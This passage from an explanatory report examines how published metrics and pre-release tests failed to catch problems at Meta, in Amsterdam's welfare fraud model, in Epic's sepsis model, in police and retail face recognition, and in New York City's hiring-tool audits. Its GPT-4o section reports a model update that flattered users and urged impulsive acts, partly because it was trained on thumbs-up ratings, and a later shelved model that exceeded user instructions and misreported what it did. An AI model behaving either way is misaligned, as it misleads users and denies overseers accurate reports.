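The jury based the penalty on a count of people. The judge told jurors to estimate how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. According to MLex, the jury found 37,500 violations on each of two claims, deceptive practices and unconscionable practices, and applied the maximum of $5,000 per violation. The 37,500 figure is equal to about a fifth of Instagram's monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024, who numbered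 about 195,000.

Meta said it would appeal. It said it worked hard to keep people safe and was "clear about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors or harmful content".

A judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, and this time the published metrics came up. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, he found that Meta's enforcement reports, with their prevalence figures, were "insufficient to disclose to the public and to New Mexicans the risks" to young users and did not correct Meta's misrepresentations. One problem was that few users would come across the reports, since the home page of Meta's website had no direct link to the section that held them and users saw no link when signing up.

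Biedscheid did not find that the prevalence figures were false, but Nathaniel Lubin, a witness for the state, testified that the reports measured Meta's "own ability to detect problems" instead of how common the problems were. This criticism is fair for the proactive rate but less fair for prevalence, which is estimated from a sample of views and so can include posts that Meta's software missed. Prevalence still depends on Meta's rules and its reviewers' judgement.

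Two other pieces of evidence point to limits that better sampling would not fix. In an internal presentation from June 2023, Meta researchers acknowledged that teenagers "have worse integrity experiences than adults", which a single figure for all users would hide. A sample of content views also misses harm that comes from introducing users to each other rather than from posts. In October 2020, an employee wrote in an internal chat that the feature that suggests new contacts was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules.

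Police described the opposite problem: too many wrong or useless flags. US companies send reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes them to police. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit for internet crimes against children, testified that most of the reports his officers received from Meta were "junk tips". About three-quarters also required a warrant before officers could open them, because nobody at Meta had looked at the material first. A company that counted only the reports it sent would miss both problems. Biedscheid ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new abuse material involving users in New Mexico before sending it.

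Biedscheid also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, on top of the jury's penalty. Meta had argued that many things harm teenagers' mental health and that other companies share the blame. He agreed with both points, and reduced the fund partly because of the other companies' role, but still held Meta responsible for its contribution. He rejected the state's request for an independent monitor, calling its proposed standards vague.

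One of his own standards is also vague. The order requires Meta to report its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material and improve it by at least 5% over five years, but does not define the rate. The denominator of a true detection rate would have to include an estimate of the material that Meta fails to find. If Meta used something like its proactive rate instead, it could start near 99%, leaving no room for a 5% improvement. If the starting rate were 60%, the target could be either 63% or 65%, depending on whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points.

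Another part of the order may do more for independent measurement. It requires Meta to keep its library of public content open to researchers, and university boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers and projects qualify.

### The second verdict, on Facebook's public claims

The March verdict was about children, but New Mexico's other lawsuit dealt more directly with what Facebook had said about hate speech. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 another Santa Fe jury found 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives wilfully deceptive. The jury found violations in all five categories of statement listed in *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026): users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the rules, and the company's investigation of apps after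 the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

Jurors judged each statement separately, so the verdict is relevant to the proactive rate only if one of the statements they found deceptive relied on it. They could find that an executive misled people about hate speech without finding that Facebook's statistics were wrong.

This jury counted violations by the possible audience for each statement, whereas the March jury had to estimate how many young people would have acted differently. It assigned 2.1 million violations, roughly the population of New Mexico, to each of 11 statements in major news outlets, and about 1.39 million, an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020, to each of 15 statements made through the company's own channels. The total was 43.9 million.

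At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, Meta would have owed about $219.5 billion. Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion on 21 October. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), he found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them.

Meta argued that so large a fine would be unconstitutional, and that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. It also said that the First Amendment protects its right to manage its platforms as it thinks best. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said that Meta had signalled it would appeal, and that he expected the appeal to take three or four years.

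### The states' federal case

The allegation about the user surveys never reached a verdict. The attorneys general of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey led the federal case, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Meta settled in the second week, and the judge signed the agreement on 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The settlement covered the 29 states in the trial and many others. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main competitors adopt similar protections for young people.

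Meta did not admit wrongdoing, according to News From The States. The survey figures therefore remain part of an allegation, and no court has ruled on whether publishing prevalence without those figures was deceptive.

The settlement provides for more outside scrutiny than EY's examination did. Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* describes an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, who can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. The auditor's job is to check that Meta carries out the settlement, which is not the same as checking whether its published metrics are informative. But the agreement bars Meta from making further false, misleading or deceptive statements, according to the California Attorney General. A correctly calculated figure could in principle break that rule if Meta presented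 it misleadingly.

### From missed posts to mistaken removals

More than a year before these trials, Meta had changed which errors it emphasised. On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's software would search only for the most serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Meta would wait for a user report before acting on less serious ones. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would miss more harmful content, but said it would also take down fewer posts by innocent people.

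Meta supported the decision with an error estimate. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%. That is a serious problem when a company removes millions of items a day. Meta gave no matching estimate of how much harmful content the old system had missed. Zuckerberg also described the recent US elections as a cultural turning point towards free speech, so Meta may have used the estimate to justify a decision it had already made for political reasons.

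Meta's reports since then have emphasized mistaken removals. In May 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Prevalence had stayed roughly level for most kinds of violation, with small rises for bullying and violent content. Later that year, Meta began to report precision, which was above 90% on Facebook.

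Fewer mistakes benefit the people whose posts stay up. But, as Social Media Today objected, they may only mean that Meta is removing less. Suppose the platform in the earlier example correctly removes 4,000 of its 100,000 hateful posts and wrongly removes 700 harmless ones. If it then becomes more cautious and removes 2,000 hateful posts and 200 harmless ones, wrongful removals fall by 71% and precision rises from 85% to 91%, but recall drops from 4% to 2%.

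Prevalence should reflect some of that loss, but the new rules make it hard to compare with earlier figures. Reviewers label the sampled posts according to Meta's current policies, so a post that counted as hate speech in 2024 but is now allowed no longer adds to prevalence, however many people see it. The proactive rate has changed meaning too, because it should fall if Meta waits for users to report most hateful posts, even if the software is as good as before. Repeating the old user surveys would avoid both problems, because the answers do not depend on Meta's rules.

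## Pilots and monitoring after release

Facebook's user surveys recorded experiences that its published figures left out, but by then the software had been running for years. A pilot, which runs a system on real cases for a limited time, can reveal such gaps sooner. If a system goes straight into full use, only monitoring can reveal them.

Amsterdam's welfare department, the hospital software company Epic and OpenAI each had a system that did well in testing but badly in use. Amsterdam discovered the problem during a pilot that lasted a few months, and OpenAI discovered it within days of updating ChatGPT. Epic's model was already running in hundreds of hospitals when outside researchers published a large test of it.

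### How Amsterdam measured and reduced bias

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers did by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. More than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong, and the city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find errors in a higher share of them.

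Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The city gave them its code and ran their tests on its own records, but returned only totals because of privacy law. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the background.

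The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. For the original version, Lighthouse Reports gives these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
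| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The pattern resembles that of COMPAS. Flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were also more likely to be flagged.

The city chose to equalise the measure in the last row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical because it requires investigating only the flagged applications, whereas calculating a false positive rate requires knowing how many of the unflagged ones were sound.

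However, equal shares can still leave unequal risks. If p is the share of a group's applications that need investigation, then

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

The figures in the table imply that p was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

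In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few developers do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

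To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. Among sound applications, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and the need for investigation, and the retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

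Whether the project continued depended on the bias figure. The team knew that the city would cancel it if they could not correct the bias, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

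The correction had side effects that the chosen measure did not show. The gap in the share of wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that disparity grew too, but the city had not tested for bias against parents. Better prediction might have narrowed several gaps at once, but reweighting does not give a model new information about applicants.

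### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran between April and August 2023, though accounts differ on the exact dates. The model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to the journalists, it also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate.

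A plausible explanation for the extra flags is that more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. If 7% of new applications really needed investigation, and the original model kept the error rates it had for Dutch applicants, the share of its flags that were right would fall from 60% to about 11%. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and the city could easily have raised it.

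Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. The data scientists had tuned the weights on older cases, and the new applicants may have differed from the old ones in relevant ways.

The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. That conflicts with the journalists' account that the model flagged more people and was right about equally often, which would mean more false positives. The two sides may have used different baselines. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, in which case any comparison with the old method relied on figures from an earlier period. But according to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed the same applications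 in parallel.

The city had good reason to call the evidence on bias inconclusive, since the pilot was small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% difference would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about 315 people, a fifth of all applicants.

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but De Koning accepted that the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He had made preventing unintended discrimination a condition, and nobody could show with certainty that the model met it, so the inconclusive result counted against the system.

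That burden of proof was politically easier to impose because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud. Groot Wassink later told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had defended a biased algorithm.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. The company reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

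*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the sepsis model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

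The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it produced alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were right. Doctors had often recognised the sepsis anyway. The alerts could most clearly have helped the 183 patients (7% of all sepsis cases) whom the model caught and who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It also said the model was meant to find patients whose sepsis was hard to recognise. A higher threshold would reduce alerts but leave the AUC unchanged, so Epic's reply does not explain the difference between 0.63 and the company's figures.

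The timing of the predictions probably explains some of it. The original model used doctors' orders, including orders for antibiotics, as inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A high AUC that includes late predictions is accurate, but those predictions are of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment.

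Epic released a revised model in 2022. It relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and Epic recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients. These changes address the main criticisms. But local training also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about the version running at another, so each hospital needs to test its own.

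A model with a poor AUC can still be useful if staff respond well to its alerts. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed doctors and pharmacists the alerts for only some patients. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. The trial measured how the alerts affected care, which neither Epic's AUC nor the Michigan AUC measured.

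Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before a large independent test existed, most likely because it was convenient. It came with records software they already used, so they did not have to buy another product and connect it to their systems. Epic's AUC may have reassured them, but this does not show that a lower figure would have stopped them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had more warning than Epic's customers. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

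Part of the cause was how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

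Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the new version with the old one by giving the new one to a small number of users. The results of both looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

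The A/B test was also weak because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly to earn those ratings. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well on the test. Developers who used Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the finished language model had a similar problem.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each new model by hand, said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back, but "decided to launch the model due to the positive signals from the users". This is unusually direct evidence that a favourable metric caused a deployment decision. OpenAI wrote this account after the failure, when blaming a blind spot in its tests was more comfortable than blaming haste, but it also admitted that it had overruled a warning.

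The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even a few days of exposure could affect many people, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

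OpenAI says it monitored early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", but gives no figures. User feedback had also been part of the A/B test that the model passed. Full release brought far more users and, probably more important, complaints in their own words. A user who posts an absurdly flattering answer makes the problem obvious in a way that a count of thumbs-up ratings cannot, because the count doesn't show whether people liked an answer because it flattered them.

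OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about the April update could have been enough to stop it.

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a more advanced model it had planned to release in October. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), OpenAI's tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and give an inaccurate account of what it had done. Because the tests covered this misbehaviour, OpenAI found it and stopped the release before the public had used the model.

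### Who could stop each system, and at what cost

| System | Who found the failure | Who could stop it | What stopping cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | The city, during its pilot | The alderman for social affairs | The hoped-for savings, and a return to caseworkers with biases of their own |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Researchers at a university hospital, after wide adoption | Epic, or each hospital for itself | Any early warnings that had helped patients |
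| GPT-4o update | OpenAI, within days of release | OpenAI | About a day's work, and the update's other improvements |

OpenAI could act quickly because it ran the only copy of the system and still had the previous version. Hospitals that used the same sepsis model each had to decide whether to switch it off. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, when the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was producing spurious warnings, as Finlayson and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

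People who raised doubts early usually had no power to stop a deployment. OpenAI's testers could only advise. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to Smart Check in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables that the committee objected to, including age, and continued with the project. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

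Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Continuing would not have recovered that money, so by stopping the city gave up only what the model might still have achieved. It had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year, but the pilot gave little reason to expect them. The city also returned to a manual process that it had itself found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

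Stopping is harder when the people in charge feel the drawbacks immediately. British police chiefs returned to a more biased face recognition threshold within about a month because the stricter one had produced fewer leads. Groot Wassink had more reason to stop, since another discrimination scandal would have hurt him more than losing an unproven tool.

Even a well-run pilot exposes the people in it to some risk. Amsterdam's earlier trial on old applications had no consequences for applicants, but during the pilot a wrong flag could lead to an investigation and a delayed payment. ChatGPT's users had not volunteered to test the April update, and OpenAI had not announced it. The company has since said it plans to let users opt in to testing some early versions.

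Monitoring also depends on what somebody records. Hospitals usually diagnose sepsis eventually, even when the model gave no warning, so researchers could count the cases it had missed. Amsterdam had no such record for most of the applications that Smart Check passed as sound, because nobody investigated them. A user of OpenAI's model who enjoyed the flattery and made a bad decision because of it had no reason to press thumbs-down.

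Bias against small groups is the easiest to overlook. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned before the pilot that a model corrected for nationality could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postal codes. The pilot was barely large enough to compare men with women, so it had little chance of detecting bias against smaller groups like these.

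## What courts, regulators and interviews reveal about checks before deployment

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias before using it on real applicants, and journalists could later read the results. Outsiders rarely learn that much about how an organisation checked a system before deploying it. Some of what they know comes from courts and regulators, which can demand documents, and some from researchers who interview developers. Neither source gives a typical picture. A case reaches court because somebody objected strongly enough to sue, and developers may leave out embarrassing details when they describe their own checks.

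### South Wales Police and the duty to find out

In 2017 South Wales Police began a trial of live face recognition on streets and at concerts and sports events, using NEC's NeoFace Watch software. Edward Bridges, a local resident, challenged the force over two occasions when he said its cameras had scanned him. He lost at first, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds (*R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*). The judges found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient. They also found that the force had not met its equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider whether their policies might discriminate.

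Bridges complained that the force had never found out whether the software was biased, though he did not allege that it was. The judges agreed that the force had neither tested for bias nor asked anyone independent to do so.

The force relied on a count by one of its officers, Dominic Edgell, of the 290 alerts from about a year of use.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
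| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 34% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 18% |
| Total | 290 | 82 | 208 | 28% |

About 98% of the people in both the correct and the false alerts were white. Edgell concluded that he had "seen no bias based on either gender or ethnicity", although an alert for a woman was only about half as likely to be correct as one for a man. Some of the women's false alerts involved two people on the watchlist whose features resembled many other faces.

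The judges' more basic objection was that Edgell did not know who had walked past the cameras. Women accounted for 40% of the false alerts. If half the people scanned were women, their false positive rate was about a third lower than men's. If only a quarter were women, as might happen at a sports event, their rate was twice as high. The force could not tell which was closer to the truth because, to protect privacy, it almost immediately deleted the faces that set off no alert. The National Physical Laboratory's later test of NEC software avoided this problem by using volunteers.

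The force's operating procedure did cap the "false positive alert rate" at 1 in 1,000. Since 72% of the alerts were false, the limit must have been a share of faces scanned, not of alerts. It also covered all groups combined, so the force could have stayed within it while the software made far more mistakes about one group than another.

The force argued that officers checked every match before acting. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when identifying strangers, and that the force could not learn from these checks whether its software was biased. An NEC employee said the training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but the company would not release the details. The judges accepted that NEC might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that these did not excuse the force's own failure to check. They also noted that the force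 had obtained NEC's statement only after Bridges sued. The force therefore used the statement and Edgell's count to defend its trial of the software, and cannot have relied on either when deciding to start it.

The lower court had seen "an air of unreality" in the complaint because nobody had firm evidence that the software was biased. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes the underlying dispute as one over whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm. The Court of Appeal put that burden on the police. This seems right, since Bridges's own expert could not assess the software without data that NEC refused to share.

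The judges declared that the force had acted unlawfully but set no maximum error rate, because the equality duty governs how an authority reaches a decision and leaves the authority to weigh the results. A force that properly investigates a bias could therefore still decide to use the software. When police chiefs went back to the lower threshold in 2024, they knew from a laboratory test that their database searches were biased.

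### Rite Aid's untested alerts

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, sued the company in December 2023. Rite Aid settled, so no judge or jury tested the allegations described below.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not ask its first supplier whether anyone had tested the facial recognition software for accuracy. The supplier had said it made "no representations or warranties" about accuracy. Rite Aid knew about false matches by the time it turned to a second supplier, but again did not ask for test results. Its watchlist held pictures, many of them blurry, of tens of thousands of people, because head office had told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Most entries came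 with instructions for employees to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

Over five days, one picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another picture in May 2020. Over the following months, it produced over 1,000 alerts, 99% of them from the Los Angeles area, and accounted for nearly 5% of all the company's alerts.

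Rite Aid could have found these errors by sorting its own alerts by picture and location, without laboratory tests or labelled photographs. If one picture triggered alerts at 130 stores across the country in five days, some of those matches had to be false, because nobody could visit that many stores in that time. But the company kept no accurate record of what happened after an alert. Its later software let employees report a "bad match", and company policy required them to, but the FTC says Rite Aid did not make sure that they did. The agency also says that false positives were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly White ones.

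Rite Aid never asked for accuracy figures, so a favourable one does not seem to have misled it. A buyer may care too little about accuracy for a misleading figure to matter. But regulators pick cases that look bad, and Rite Aid was already under a 2010 FTC order over data security, so its conduct is weak evidence of what other retailers did.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and made it delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The company must have solid proof of accuracy before it uses any similar system, and must shut the system down if it later has reason to believe that errors are contributing to a risk of harm. These terms go further than the *Bridges* declaration because they specify what the company must do about a bad result.

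### A required number with no pass mark

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*:

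impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

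The law therefore allows a tool to be used once a number exists, whatever the number is. Its supporters expected that publishing the number would help applicants avoid biased employers and lead employers to choose fairer tools to protect their reputations and stay out of court.

The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group but does not measure whether it selects the right people, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well. For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

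The city's rules leave much of the method to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors must decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The audits that employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the search and follow-up enquiries found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

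The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law did not cover them, since it applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different obligations, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said it did not apply to them. The sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates.

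One employer replied that it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York. The law changed that deployment decision, but the employer avoided the audit rather than responding to its result.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers had a reason to hide low ratios, which could help rejected applicants sue. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost more. In companion interviews, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. They have a commercial interest in the problem, so their estimate needs some caution, but it is hard to reconcile with the published figures unless employers were withholding the worst results.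 The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit may contain a dozen or more ratios, one for each sex, race and combination of the two, so most audits can have a low ratio even when most ratios are high. The low ratios appeared only when auditors separated people by race, or by race and sex together, and never when they compared men with women alone.

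Many of the audits were weak evidence for or against bias. Employers may pool their data with other customers of the same supplier, so an employer's published audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies on tools from the supplier HireVue seemed to share some results. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and some generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will nearly always be about equal across groups, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

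The most common problem was missing information about the applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these people outnumbered those with complete records. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere from

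s / (n + x) to (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose a tool selected 80 of 200 women and half of the men, which gives women a ratio of 0.8. If another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53, if none of them were selected, to 1.2, if all of them were. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that it is extreme to assume everyone missing belongs to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%, which is still far too high for a reader to take a published ratio at face value.

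Lawmakers had intended the audit figures to warn applicants, but some suppliers presented the audits as proof of fairness. One wrote in a public report that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the report did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### Why so few complaints arrived

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law, and it received very few. This did not necessarily mean that employers were complying, because rejected applicants would seldom know that software had been involved, and many complaints may not have reached the department. In 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, had staff call the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department,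 according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. The count depended on how thoroughly reviewers checked, as Facebook's proactive rate did. The department's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

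The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when the agency brought the Rite Aid case. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from him, with more money and staff. Better enforcement would produce more audits and more complete ones, but it could not make an employer drop a tool with a bad ratio, because the law does not require that.

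*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. Employers must also tell employees about the AI, but the state has postponed its detailed rules on how to do so. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits, although courts may consider an employer's bias testing when someone sues. Illinois does not require employers to test for discriminatory effects, so an employer there could use a tool without knowing whether it discriminates. New York City requires testing and leaves discrimination itself to other laws, but an employer could avoid the testing by deciding that its tool falls outside the law.

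### What developers say about their own checks

Court records and audits seldom explain why nobody ran a test earlier. Three studies asked the people who build the systems.

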